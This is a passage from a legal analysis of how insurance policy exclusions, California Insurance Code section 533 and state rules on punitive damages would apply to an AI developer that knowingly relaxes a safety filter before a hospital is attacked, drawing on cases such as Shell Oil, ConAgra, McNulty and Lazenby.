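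A developer could lose cover under this clause even if it believed that nobody would get hurt. For example, if a statute requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, knowingly dropping a safeguard might count as a knowing violation. An executive who had honestly misread the statute would have a stronger argument for cover, because the clause applies only to intentional or knowing violations.

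Beazley must nevertheless keep paying for the defense until there is "a final non-appealable adjudication establishing such conduct". That means a court must have found the misconduct and the developer must have no appeals left. Criminal charges, a leaked memo or the insurer's own investigation would not be enough. Neither would a negligence verdict, which doesn't establish fraud, or an ordinary settlement, which ends the case without a finding.

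Suppose the hospital sues in 2027, a jury finds fraud in 2030, and the developer's last appeal fails in 2032. The insurer would pay the developer's lawyers for five years before the exclusion ended its obligation. But under Beazley's form, legal costs reduce the policy limit. If the developer had $20 million of cover and $12 million went to lawyers, only $8 million would remain for the hospital, even if the developer had done nothing dishonest.

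The exclusion's wording determines how much protection the company gets. In Beazley's form, the exception for final adjudication applies only to defense costs. If the developer settled with the hospital, the insurer could therefore refuse to contribute and try to prove the fraud on its own. The standard cyber form drafted by Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) has similar wording. However, PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced Part Two* (2021), a commentary for insurance professionals, reads the whole exclusion as requiring a final finding. On that reading, the developer would keep its cover if it settled.

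Neither form specifies which proceeding must produce the finding. The insurer might therefore sue the developer separately and ask that court to find fraud. Some D&O policies prevent this by requiring a finding "in the underlying action", meaning the lawsuit for which the company wants cover. According to PropertyCasualty360, an earlier version of the ISO form excluded any claim in which an insured person pleaded guilty or no contest. The 2021 version dropped that exclusion, though a conviction that followed the plea might still count as a final adjudication.

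A developer that goes to trial to clear its name takes two risks. The jury might find fraud, which would end its cover. And if the developer had refused a settlement that the insurer recommended and the hospital would have accepted, Beazley would pay only 60% of any damages above the proposed settlement. If the developer refused to settle for $5 million and then lost a $15 million judgment, it would bear $4 million of the $10 million difference, not counting its deductible and legal costs.

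Another exclusion in the same Beazley form may matter more to an AI developer. It applies to "actual or alleged" deceptive trade practices, misleading advertising and failure of a product to match its represented quality or performance, and it does not require a final adjudication. If the hospital alleged that the developer had advertised a filter it no longer ran, the insurer could refuse from the start to fund the defense. Developers are more exposed to that allegation if they publish detailed promises about their safeguards and later weaken those safeguards.

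### Losses the company already knew about

Liability policies don't cover injuries that the company already knew about when the policy began. General liability policies define this knowledge narrowly, so knowing about a danger doesn't count. Under DAN RRG's form, a company knows of an injury once it reports the injury to an insurer, receives a claim for it, or otherwise becomes aware that it "has occurred or has begun to occur".

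A second case about Peterson's heating oil shows how narrow this rule can be. The company knew of allegations about oil it had sold between 2012 and 2019, and another of its insurers, Federated, argued that this knowledge barred cover for later sales under a 2019 policy. Haynes Boone reports that the First Circuit disagreed, because each customer's oil was a separate occurrence and knowing about one customer's damage was not the same as knowing about another's. By this logic, a developer that knew attackers had used its relaxed filter against a school in March could still have cover for an attack on a hospital in July. But the school attack would help the insurer prove that the developer expected the hospital attack.

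Tech E&O and cyber policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier, so insurers worry that companies will buy cover after discovering a mistake. Beazley excludes an earlier act if senior people knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that it might lead to a claim. An insurer can prove this much more easily than knowledge of an actual injury. An executive who read the warning about the filter could reasonably have foreseen a claim, even if no one had yet attacked a hospital.

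The insurer applies that test as of a "continuity date" listed in the policy, typically the start of the company's first policy with that insurer. Suppose the developer has been insured by Beazley since 2024, relaxes the filter in October 2026 and renews in January 2027. The exclusion wouldn't apply, because nobody in 2024 could have foreseen a claim from the change. If the developer instead switched to Beazley in January 2027, Beazley could rely on what the executive knew in October. A developer that has just weakened a safeguard therefore has a good reason not to change insurers.

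The developer could also report the problem to its insurer. Beazley lets a company give notice of a circumstance that could reasonably lead to a claim, and treats any resulting claim as if it had been made on the date of the notice. The notice must describe the act, the injury that may result and how the company first learned of the problem. If the developer gave notice but left the filter unchanged, later claims about the filter would fall under its current policy, but it would also have created a dated record that it knew of the danger.

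### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company can know something only through its people, and a policy's severability wording determines whether one person's knowledge or misconduct counts against the company and everyone else insured under the same policy.

Under Beazley's conduct exclusion, only the acts and knowledge of a "Control Group" count against the company. The group consists of partners, directors, corporate officers, the top lawyer, the risk manager and people in similar positions. If an engineer secretly disabled the filter to help a friend attack the hospital, the company would keep its cover unless someone in that group had been involved or had known. Cover can therefore depend on job titles. A head of safety research who wasn't an officer might know more about the danger than anyone on the board, yet her knowledge might not count.

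The ISO cyber form is harsher on the company. Its conduct exclusion applies if an executive committed the wrongful act or "knew, or had reason to know" that an employee had. An unopened email describing the engineer's scheme would give the executive reason to know. The form also removes an employee's own cover if the employee learned of the misconduct and "remained passive", as PropertyCasualty360 quotes it, so an engineer who kept quiet about a colleague's fraud could lose cover.

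One policy can contain different rules for different exclusions. The ISO form's prior-knowledge exclusion applies if "any" insured was aware of a wrongful act before the policy began. If a junior engineer discovered the tampering in December and the policy started in January, the company could lose its cover under this exclusion even if the conduct exclusion did not apply.

General liability policies usually have no list of senior people. They exclude harm that "the" insured expected or intended. They also usually treat each insured separately, so the engineer's intent would not automatically become the company's. The California Supreme Court likewise considered the abuse in *Ledesma* from the employer's point of view. A policy that excluded harm intended by "any" insured would be far riskier for the company.

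Severability wording helps most when the misconduct is a rogue employee's. It would help a company much less if its senior leadership knowingly approved a weaker safety framework, because their knowledge counts as the company's under almost any wording. It might still protect a director who had no part in the decision and knew nothing about it.

### What the insurer has to prove

The policyholder generally has to show that there was an accident, but the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Haynes Boone observed that insurers in 2025 increasingly argued that there was no accident, which spared them from having to prove an exclusion. In states that look at the harm to decide whether there was an accident, both arguments depend on nearly the same facts, so the burden of proof could decide a close case.

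The exclusion's wording can also matter after the families win at trial. Suppose they sue for negligence, a defective product and conscious disregard, and the jury returns a general verdict, which states only that the developer is liable for $200 million. Nobody can tell whether the jurors thought the executives were careless or knew that patients would die. Since the verdict doesn't establish that the developer expected the deaths, the insurer would have to prove it in a separate lawsuit. If the policy required a finding of misconduct in the families' own case, the insurer could no longer use the exclusion.

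A special verdict, in which jurors answer separate questions about each claim, could solve the insurer's problem. But the insurer usually isn't a party to the families' lawsuit, and the defense lawyer it pays must protect the developer, which may prefer an unclear verdict. The families may too, because they want the insurer's money. Some courts also make the insurer bear the burden of dividing a mixed verdict if it controlled the defense and never warned the policyholder to request a more detailed one.

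Even a finding that justifies punitive damages may not trigger an exclusion for intended harm. In California, a finding of malice based on conscious disregard wouldn't prove that the developer was substantially certain the deaths would occur. In a case over the hospital's financial losses, an insurer using wording like Beazley's could argue that a finding of "malice" means the developer committed a "malicious" act. The developer would reply that "malicious" ordinarily implies a wish to do harm, and that courts interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. The developer probably has the better argument, though a policy that defined "malicious" could change the answer.

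### AI exclusions and policies written for AI

Many insurers now exclude AI altogether, in which case these clauses make no difference. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies even to the "development" of AI, which would leave an AI developer with very little cover (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The law firm Fenwick finds similarly broad exclusions in D&O policies, while cyber policies have changed least (*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*). But several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed (Ropes & Gray, *Old Policies for New Technology*). In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions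 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that nobody would know how widely the exclusions applied until companies renewed their policies. Policyholders can also negotiate. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) suggests narrowing an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI to claims "for" its negligent use, which would help a law firm or a retailer more than a company whose whole business is AI.

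Specialist insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures, but there is little public evidence of how these policies treat deliberate conduct. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) appear not to have published their policy forms, so outsiders must rely mostly on marketing material.

Armilla's product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, advertises limits of up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model. The listed cover includes financial loss from model errors, agents' mistakes, privacy leaks and property damage, but not bodily injury. The page does not mention intentional acts, punitive damages or abandoned safeguards. In one example, the policy pays after a purchasing agent's accuracy falls below a level written into the policy. Leung and colleagues describe Munich Re's aiSure as backing a performance guarantee that the policyholder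 gives its customers.

Measuring a model's performance doesn't show why it fell short. Without a conduct exclusion, a developer could deliberately weaken its model and collect a payout, so these policies probably have one. Leung and colleagues also found no product that publicly claimed to cover "AI-washing", or misrepresenting a company's use of AI. They regard this as the familiar exclusion of intentional acts applied to a new subject.

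An insurer might be able to refuse a claim over an abandoned safeguard without proving intent. Some insurers now require companies to disclose their AI use and governance as a condition of cover, and Ropes & Gray point out that the quality of this governance can affect whether the policy pays. Certification could have a similar effect. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says that its certification under AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, makes its insurance possible. Some standards require new technical tests every quarter, according to Trout and colleagues, so a company that dropped a safeguard might fail the next round.

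Suppose the developer describes its hacking filter when it applies for a policy, relaxes the filter in March and submits the hospital's claim in July. To use a conduct exclusion, the insurer would have to prove dishonesty or a knowing violation. If keeping the filter was a condition of cover, the insurer might only have to show that the developer changed it without permission. A developer that expects to revise its safeguards should therefore negotiate a right to do so after notifying the insurer. State law can still forbid an insurer from paying for willful wrongdoing, even if the policy covers it.

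## Laws that forbid insuring willful wrongdoing

A developer with enough bargaining power might persuade its insurer to delete the exclusion for expected or intended harm, but state law could still stop the insurer from paying for the hospital deaths. According to Chambers' *Insurance & Reinsurance 2025* (2025), courts treat a policy much like any other contract, but they won't enforce a term that violates the public policy of the state whose law governs the contract.

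*What Can't Be Insured* (Pantin, 2023) traces the rule against insuring willful wrongdoing to the early eighteenth century and illustrates it with a homeowner who douses her house in gasoline and sets it on fire. She can't collect on her fire insurance, even if her policy doesn't exclude arson. The same rule applies to liability insurance, which covers money the policyholder owes to someone else. Courts wouldn't enforce an insurer's promise to cover deliberate harm, even if the insurer had charged extra for it.

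States disagree about how willful the conduct must be before the bar applies, and California's answer matters most to the developers based there.

### California's section 533

Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer need not pay for a loss "caused by the wilful act of the insured", but it must still pay if the insured or its agents were merely negligent (FindLaw, *California Code, Insurance Code*). The legislature has not changed the wording since 1873.

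This raises the same difficulty as the accident requirement, since most negligence involves a deliberate act of some kind. In *Clemmer v. Hartford Insurance Co.* (1978), a doctor had shot his employer dead, and the victim's family wanted the killer's liability insurer to pay. The state's supreme court wrote that section 533 applies only to an act done with a "preconceived design to inflict injury". The court seemed to choose a test that would suit a developer very well, since companies that release risky products almost never have such a design.

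The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.* (1991). A man who had repeatedly molested a neighbor's five-year-old daughter claimed he had meant her no harm. Before trial, the girl and her mother dropped every claim of intentional wrongdoing, leaving only negligence. They won $500,000 and sought it from his homeowner's insurer. The court held that the insurer did not have to pay for the molestation. It explained that the phrase in *Clemmer* concerned whether the killer was sane enough to intend his act, and that some acts are so harmful in themselves that a sane person who means to do them also means the harm.

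The insurer had reserved its right to dispute cover, so the finding of negligence did not bind it. The hospital patients' families could face the same problem if they left out claims of deliberate harm so that the developer's insurance would pay.

Releasing a model isn't inherently harmful, so cover would depend on what the developer knew. The California Court of Appeal set the test in *Shell Oil Co. v. Winterthur Swiss Ins. Co* (1993). From 1952, Shell made pesticides on part of an Army site in Colorado and sent toxic waste to open basins. Ducks died on the site's lakes, including 1,200 in the spring of 1952, and crops failed on a nearby farm. In October 1983, Shell sued the insurers that had sold it about 800 policies. Two months later, the state and federal governments sued Shell over a cleanup estimated at $1.8 billion. Section 533 applied even to the older policies that had no exclusion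 for intended damage.

The court held that an act is willful if the insured does it to cause damage, or does it deliberately "with knowledge that damage is highly probable or substantially certain to result". It regarded "highly probable" and "substantially certain" as nearly the same. Recklessness falls short of both, and *J. C. Penney* had already said that reckless acts remain insurable. *Shell Oil* explained the difference using the tort law principle that intent becomes recklessness as the chance of harm drops below substantial certainty. A reckless person may know that harm is a strong possibility and still hope, or even expect, that it won't happen.

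The test also depends on what the insured actually believed. The trial judge had told the jury to deny cover if Shell *should* have known that damage would follow, so the appeals court reversed part of the judgment. But it warned that a claim of ignorance is unlikely to succeed if the company avoided confirming its suspicions. A company whose executive leaves a warning unopened because he can guess what it says is more likely to lose cover than one whose executive missed it.

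Under this test, the executive who reads the warning about the filter and approves the release, hoping that nobody will exploit it, has probably kept the company's insurance for compensatory damages. The jury might still award punitive damages. In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982), a passenger accused a drunk driver of consciously disregarding other people's safety, and the California Supreme Court accepted that this could be malice, which permits punitive damages. But the court also remarked that such conduct isn't willful under section 533, and *J. C. Penney* later repeated the remark. The law firm Blank Rome's *California Corner* advises policyholders not to assume that the section applies, and notes that it generally doesn't cover reckless or grossly negligent conduct.

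### Selling a product known to be harmful

Companies that knowingly sell a dangerous product have less access to insurance than this suggests. In the California Court of Appeal case *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2022), ConAgra had inherited, through a series of mergers, the liabilities of Fuller, a manufacturer that promoted lead paint for use inside homes before 1951. A court first ordered ConAgra and two other companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard, and each eventually settled for about $102 million. ConAgra wanted its insurers to cover its share.

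Courts had already found that Fuller knew the paint would deteriorate and that the dust would poison children. ConAgra argued that Fuller could know about this hazard without being substantially certain of harm, because children would be harmed only if people followed its advertising, painted their rooms with lead, and let the paint decay over decades. The judges disagreed, reasoning that lead paint inevitably deteriorates, so a company that knew what the dust would do also knew that harm was practically certain. They didn't require that the harm follow quickly, or that anyone prove a particular advertisement had put lead in a particular house.

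ConAgra itself had never been in the lead paint business, but the court held that this made no difference, because a company that takes over another's liabilities in a merger also takes over its position under section 533. An AI developer that merges with a rival could inherit uninsurable liabilities in the same way.

The other two companies litigated their insurance elsewhere, NL Industries in New York and Sherwin-Williams in Ohio, and the trial judges there reached a different conclusion. Each found that the company had known of the dangers of lead paint but had not expected or intended the harm. An appeals court affirmed the New York ruling in 2022. Sherwin-Williams still lost, because the Ohio judge decided that payments into the fund weren't "damages".

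New York bars coverage only when the insured intended the injury, and its courts distinguish intending harm from knowing of a risk. In one earlier case there, selling asbestos while knowing its dangers did not amount to intending harm. But the New York judge also asked whether harm had been substantially certain, so a developer that knew an attack was coming could still lose its coverage. Delaware is far more permissive. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), its supreme court applied Delaware law to the D&O insurance of Dole Food, a Delaware corporation based in California, and held that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insuring fraud. A developer incorporated in Delaware would want the same treatment but may not get it under a general liability policy. The Delaware judge in Meta's case, for instance, applied California law.

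Under California's rule, an AI developer would usually be in a better position than Fuller, because a hacking attack requires someone to decide to carry it out, while lead paint decays whatever anyone does. The developer's own documents could narrow that difference. A risk report warning that criminals *will* misuse the model, and that people will die, resembles the findings against Fuller, unlike a warning that criminals *could* misuse it, which describes a risk.

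A developer also cannot rely on having foreseen only lesser harm. The *ConAgra* court drew on *FMC Corp. v. Plaisted & Companies* (1998), a pollution case in which the policyholder had expected some damage to other people's property and lost cover even for damage that exceeded or differed from what it expected. An insurer could cite *FMC* against a developer that was certain passwords would be stolen but never imagined that a hospital would shut down. The developer would answer that *FMC* concerned property damage, and that deaths are a different kind of harm.

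### Defense costs and settlements

Section 533 restricts what an insurer may pay toward a judgment or settlement, but it does not stop the insurer from paying for lawyers. In *Downey Venture v. LMI Ins. Co.* (1998), a California Court of Appeal case, the policy expressly covered malicious prosecution, or bringing a groundless case out of ill will or for some other improper purpose. Nobody can do that innocently, so the insurer could not lawfully pay damages for a policyholder's own malicious prosecution. But the court held that the insurer owed a defense, because the policy had separately promised one and paying for a lawyer after an accusation doesn't encourage the wrong.

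An insurer doesn't have to defend a company if no part of the claim could be insurable and the policy gives the company no reason to expect a defense. A developer that wants its insurer to pay its lawyers when someone accuses it of willful harm should therefore get that promise in writing.

An insurer that funds the defense while reserving its rights under section 533 has a conflict of interest, since it saves money if the families prove willfulness. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2018), a summary of the law that courts may choose to follow, the policyholder may choose its own lawyers and the insurer must pay them if the defense could be run in a way that helps the insurer and harms the policyholder.

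The law does bar the insurer from paying the damages, and the developer couldn't avoid that bar by arguing that it had relied on the insurer's promise. *Downey* recognized one exception, for a promise made after the wrong, because such a promise can't have encouraged it. If the insurer assured the developer after the hospital attack that it would pay, and the developer dismissed its own lawyer as a result, a court might require the insurer to pay.

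Section 533 also weakens the final-adjudication wording in conduct exclusions. In *Aspen v. Miller Barondess* (2023), a law firm had settled a malicious prosecution suit before trial, so no court had found that it did anything wrong. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that section 533 could apply anyway. *Ninth Circuit Holds That California Prohibition on Insuring Willful Conduct*, from the insurance law firm Wiley, reports that the court also refused to treat the policyholder's liability as merely vicarious. A California developer that settles to avoid a finding of willfulness may still have to argue about willfulness with its insurer.

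Insurance is more likely to cover a settlement if the underlying claim doesn't require a willful act. In *City of Whittier v. Everest National Insurance Company* (2023), a city had paid $3 million to settle claims that it punished six police officers for objecting to arrest quotas. The California Court of Appeal held that section 533 did not automatically bar coverage, because an employer can break the law on retaliation through conduct closer to negligence. Nor should section 533 automatically bar coverage of claims against a developer for negligence or a defective product. But in September 2025, a county that had settled a retaliation suit recovered nothing from its insurer, even though the court accepted that part of the settlement fell within an exception to section 533. This account of the case comes from *California Insurance Code Section 533 Bars Indemnity Coverage for Retaliation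 Suit* by Wiley, which represented the insurer.

Section 533.5, in the 2009 text on Justia, forbids insurance for some payments whether or not the conduct was willful. The ban applies to fines, penalties and restitution in criminal cases and in suits that the attorney general or local prosecutors bring under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. If the attorney general sued the developer for advertising a filter it no longer ran, the developer would have to pay any penalty itself.

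### Whose knowledge counts against the company

A company and its insurer can agree that a policy exclusion applies only to misconduct by senior people. They can't narrow section 533 this way, and the courts have been less generous to companies under that section than the legislature was in its rule on punitive damages.

Section 3294(b) of California's Civil Code makes an employer liable for punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if the employer authorized or approved the conduct, committed the malice, oppression or fraud itself, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the employer is a corporation, the person who did so must be an officer, a director or a managing agent. California courts define a managing agent as someone with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. A head of safety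 research who decides which safeguards each model needs might qualify without being an officer, but an engineer who tunes filters would not.

ConAgra asked for a similar limit under section 533, arguing that its insurers had to prove what Fuller's senior managers knew. The court refused, relying on *FMC*, which treats a corporation as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their jobs.

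The law is more lenient when a company is liable for an employee's willful act only because it employed him. *Downey* held that an insurer may pay for such vicarious liability, since protecting an innocent employer doesn't encourage wrongdoing. The company may have to establish that its liability is vicarious. The Ninth Circuit (2023) upheld a refusal to cover a county for retaliation, partly because the verdict forms did not show vicarious liability and nobody had instructed the jury on it. The wrongdoer's seniority also matters. *Downey* lists among the uninsurable cases one in which a company's president and principal shareholder was accused of sexually harassing employees.

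The table applies both rules to the hacking filter, assuming that California law governs and that the policy itself would cover the claim.

| What happened | Can the insurer pay compensation? | Can the jury award punitive damages? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives relax the filter after reading of a serious risk, hoping that no harm follows | Probably | Yes, if the jury finds the conduct despicable |
| Executives keep a customer's access open, knowing that he is about to attack a hospital | No | Very likely |
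| An analyst sees the attack coming, but executives who know nothing of it relax the filter | Disputed | Probably not, unless the analyst is a managing agent |
| An engineer secretly disables the filter to help the attacker | Yes, if the company is liable only as his employer | Not unless a senior person shared in the guilt |

The case of the analyst is the hardest. An insurer would cite *ConAgra* and argue that the analyst's knowledge and the executives' decision together mean the company knowingly allowed the attack, even though no single person did. The developer could then lose its insurance for compensation even though it did nothing that justifies punitive damages. It could fairly reply that earlier courts had already found that Fuller, as a company, knew of the danger when it promoted the paint, so *ConAgra* didn't have to decide whether one employee's knowledge can turn another's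 honest decision into a willful act. A court that takes the purpose of section 533 seriously should hesitate to go that far, because the law can't deter executives from taking a risk that nobody told them about.

If executives formally revise a safety framework, the developer will struggle to call its liability vicarious, because they act for the company and the revision is its own decision. Most of the argument will then be about the probability of harm. If the executives were briefed on a serious but uncertain danger, section 533 should leave the compensation insurable. If they were told that deaths were practically certain unless they kept the safeguard, the insurer could not pay any part of a judgment based on that decision.

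### Arguments over the bar

Courts usually defend the ban by citing moral hazard. A company that can pass the cost of deliberate harm to an insurer has less reason to avoid causing it. Pantin cites George Priest's 1989 work as an example of the economic view that courts should refuse cover only when it would make policyholders inefficiently careless.

Insurers can exclude deliberate harm and charge more to companies with poor safety records, so the usual objection to these laws is that insurers don't need them. The objection is sound for general liability insurance, where section 533 mostly duplicates the exclusion for expected or intended harm, but it is weaker for other policies. The insurers in *Downey* and *Whittier* sold policies that expressly listed malicious prosecution or retaliation, then invoked section 533 when the claims arrived. Premiums are also a poor defense against deliberate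 harm, because an insurer can price the chance that a developer will make a mistake, but not a decision that the developer's executives have already made and kept to themselves.

The second argument is moral. *Aspen* quotes an earlier description of section 533 as a version of the maxim that "no man shall profit from his own wrong". Although the insurer's payment goes to the families, a developer that could have paid the judgment itself still profits, because it saves that amount. The money comes from premiums that more careful companies paid. *Downey* lists protecting those policyholders as one of the section's purposes.

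The strongest argument against these laws is that they can leave victims with less compensation. Pantin cites Christopher French's 2012 article *Debunking the Myth* for the view that courts should allow cover whenever it would benefit innocent people, even if the policyholder meant the harm. Suppose the developer has $1 billion of its own and $400 million of insurance. If the families win $300 million, they collect all of it with or without the ban, which only makes the developer pay instead of the insurer. If they win $3 billion, the developer loses everything either way, but the families collect $1 billion with the ban and $1.4 billion without it.

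Defenders of the ban can reply that liability insurance exists to protect the company that buys it, and that a state wanting a fund for victims should create one openly. Legislatures have done something similar with a few kinds of insurance, such as compulsory medical malpractice cover, which Pantin notes they reformed to put compensating victims first. But no such scheme helps the families in the example, and the reply gives them no reason to accept the loss. For a catastrophe larger than the developer's assets, the families' argument seems better.

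Pantin thinks that neither incentives nor compensation explains what courts do. He argues that courts refuse cover when the policyholder had substantial control over the harmful act and the act was inherently wrong, not merely prohibited. This fits the cases better than either rival theory. Under this test, an AI developer could insure against liability for departing from a published safety framework that a statute required it to follow, which is prohibited but not necessarily inherently wrong, but not against liability for knowingly leaving a hospital open to attack. Ideas of what is inherently wrong also change. Nineteenth-century courts refused to enforce life insurance after a suicide, and cover became lawful as people came to see suicide as a result of mental illness. Opinion on AI could move the other way, and courts might come to treat some releases that now look merely reckless as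 inherently wrong.

The American Law Institute's position is closer to the critics'. Section 45 of its final *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2019) deals with "aggravated fault", which includes fraud, crime and expected or intended injury. Under section 45, insurance for such liabilities would be enforceable unless a statute or a court's declared public policy forbids it, and the same rule would apply to defense costs. According to its commentary, courts generally allow insurance for vicarious liability even if the person who did the wrong could not be insured. Section 45 gives a developer a useful argument in a state that has not settled the question, but it changes little in California, because section 533 is the kind of statute it makes an exception for.

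## State rules on insuring punitive damages

California law probably still allows insurance to cover the families' compensation, even though the executive read the warning about the hacking filter and approved the release. States have separate rules on whether an insurer may pay any punitive damages. The main arguments appear in two drunk-driving lawsuits decided in 1962 and 1964.

### The argument against cover

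Walter Smith, driving drunk in Florida at 80 miles an hour or more, hit the back of Edward McNulty's car and fled. McNulty suffered permanent brain damage, and a jury awarded him $37,500 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages. Under Smith's policy, the insurer promised to pay "all sums" he owed as damages for bodily injury, up to $50,000. McNulty asked the insurer for the full amount.

In *Northwestern National Casualty Company v. McNulty* (1962), a federal appeals court held that the insurer had to pay the compensatory damages but none of the punitive damages. Judge John Minor Wisdom concluded that the law would not enforce coverage of punitive damages even if a policy expressly promised it. He did not decide whether the wording of this policy covered them.

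Wisdom reasoned from the purpose of each kind of damages. Compensation moves a loss from an innocent person to the one who caused it, and the victim is equally well off whether the driver or his insurer pays. Florida's courts awarded punitive damages to punish and deter, which works only if the wrongdoer pays. A driver who can insure against punishment gains what Wisdom called "a freedom of misconduct". The insurer has done nothing wrong and will pass the cost on through premiums, so other drivers pay for punishing a man who endangered them. Everyone agreed that insurance against criminal fines was void, and Wisdom thought the same rule should apply to civil punishment.

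He also saw practical problems. Smith's insurer had rejected a $35,000 settlement and then conceded at trial that Smith owed compensation, without warning him that it would refuse to pay punitive damages. The court was "shocked" by this silence and left Smith and McNulty free to sue over it. But it would not make the insurer pay the punitive award, because an insurer's conduct can't create cover that public policy forbids. Wisdom also pointed out that jurors may consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages, but another rule keeps them from hearing about his insurance.

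Tulane University's guide to Wisdom's case files records that he and Judge Gewin at first favored making the insurer pay, which would have given McNulty a majority. Wisdom changed his mind after the judges' conference and twice revised his opinion to meet Gewin's objections.

Gewin agreed with the result but wrote separately. He called punitive damages "a chameleon of the law" because states and juries used the term for such different conduct. He would have denied cover for willful, malicious or fraudulent acts and let people buy it in other cases. Several states now have a similar rule.

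*McNulty* also turned out to be a poor prediction of Virginia law. Smith had bought his policy in Virginia, so Judge Wisdom had to predict how that state's courts would rule. *The Standards for & Insurability of Punitive Damages Awards*, a law-firm survey by Goldwater and Shorris that appears to date from 2016, reports that Virginia now has a statute allowing insurance for punitive damages arising from negligence but not from intentional acts. Florida kept its ban on insuring people against punitive damages for their own misconduct.

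### The argument for cover

Norman Crutchfield injured a minor, Frances Lazenby, while driving drunk in Tennessee. She won about $4,000, including $1,087 in punitive damages. His insurer paid the compensatory damages but refused to pay the punitive damages, citing *McNulty*. In *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters Insurance Co.* (1964), the state's supreme court ordered the insurer to pay them.

Justice Dyer accepted that the main purpose of punitive damages was to punish and deter. He gave three reasons for allowing cover anyway:

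- Criminal penalties had not stopped drunk drivers, so it was speculative to think that losing insurance would.
- An average policyholder who read the policy would expect it to cover every claim except one for harm he had inflicted intentionally.
- The line between ordinary negligence and negligence that justifies punishment is often fine.

The court in *Lazenby* was unwilling to cancel part of a private contract unless the harm to the public was clear. Justice White added that two juries could hear identical evidence and only one of them award punitive damages. If insurance could not cover those damages, only the driver who avoided them would be fully insured. He wrote that insurers who disliked covering punitive damages could add an exclusion. The Tennessee Supreme Court later described *Lazenby*'s rule as "well settled" in *Mullins v. Miller*.

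Neither court had any evidence about whether insurance changes behavior. Dyer's first two reasons fit a drunk driver better than an AI developer. A drunk driver already risks prison and his own life, so a gap in his insurance is unlikely to deter him. Executives who decide whether to relax a filter can ask lawyers what it might cost, and they may well be more careful if no insurer will pay the damages. A developer also buys its insurance through specialist brokers, who should know the state rules.

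Dyer's third reason applies to both. California jurors must decide whether an executive's choice was "despicable" or just a bad mistake, and two juries could easily disagree. If punitive damages can't be insured, the jury's decision determines who pays.

Finsness makes two further arguments for allowing cover. First, a company whose insurer pays a punitive award will probably face higher premiums, so it doesn't escape the punishment entirely. Second, angry juries already inflate compensation, which insurers pay without objection from the courts. The first argument is reasonable for a company that goes on buying insurance, but it has little force after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company.

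### How the states divide

The most recent full list is in *Punitive Damages, Extra Contractual Obligations, and Losses In Excess of Policy Limits* (July 2023), by the reinsurer TransRe. It classifies punitive damages as insurable in 26 states and uninsurable in 17. Insurability is uncertain to some degree in four others, and the remaining three generally don't award punitive damages.

TransRe does not say which states make an exception for vicarious liability, but Goldwater and Shorris do. The table combines the two surveys.

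| Group | States |
|---|---|
| Insurable, in some states only if the harm was not intentional (26) | Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, Delaware, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon, South Carolina, Tennessee, Vermont, Virginia, West Virginia, Wisconsin, Wyoming |
| Insurable only for vicarious liability (12) | California, Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Indiana (probably), Kansas, Maine, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania |
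| Not insurable, with no established exception (6) | Colorado, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Rhode Island, Utah |
| Unsettled (3, plus the District of Columbia) | North Dakota, South Dakota, Texas |
| Punitive damages generally unavailable (3) | Michigan, Nebraska, Washington |

The states in the first group have different rules. Nevada's statute lets an insurer pay punitive damages unless the policyholder intended to injure someone. The executive who hoped that nobody would exploit the filter could therefore be insured against punitive damages, but the one who ordered an AI agent to wreck a rival's servers could not. Kentucky and Oregon have similar rules. Hawaii and Montana allow cover only if the policy expressly includes punitive damages, so a developer whose policy makes only a general promise to pay "damages" would not be covered for them.

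North Dakota's supreme court adopted a compromise in *Continental Casualty v. Kinsey* (1993). It required an insurer to pay a punitive award but let it recover the money from the policyholder if the policyholder's own fraud had caused the injury. The victim gets paid, and the wrongdoer still bears the cost if it can repay the insurer. Goldwater and Shorris report that the court affirmed *Kinsey* in 1997 but also held that public policy forbids insurance for intentional acts. It is hard to tell how much of the compromise survives.

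More states have come to allow insurance for punitive damages, mostly for vicarious liability. RT Specialty's *Insurability of Punitive Damages*, an insurance broker's article that relies on a 2009–2010 legal guide, reports that between 1982 and 2004, three states began to allow such insurance for a defendant's own misconduct and 23 began to allow it for vicarious liability.

Counting states also understates how much the bans matter, because many of the states with the largest economies have one. In *A Review of the U.S. Punitive Damages Liability Landscape* (February 2017), Porter calculated that 20 states with some restriction produced 56% of US economic output in 2010. Adding Texas would raise the figure to about 65%. Porter was then general counsel of Chubb Bermuda, which sells policies designed to get around the bans, but his arithmetic is easy to check.

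His figures on actual awards are more striking but less reliable. Courts in 45 large counties awarded about $1.04 billion in punitive damages in 2001, only 3% of it in states with no restriction. But the three counties containing Dallas, Miami and Philadelphia accounted for almost four-fifths of the total, so a few very large verdicts could have produced the result. Finsness found a less lopsided pattern in publicly reported verdicts from 2019, with 54% of the punitive awards in states that don't allow insurance for them.

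### Why the surveys disagree

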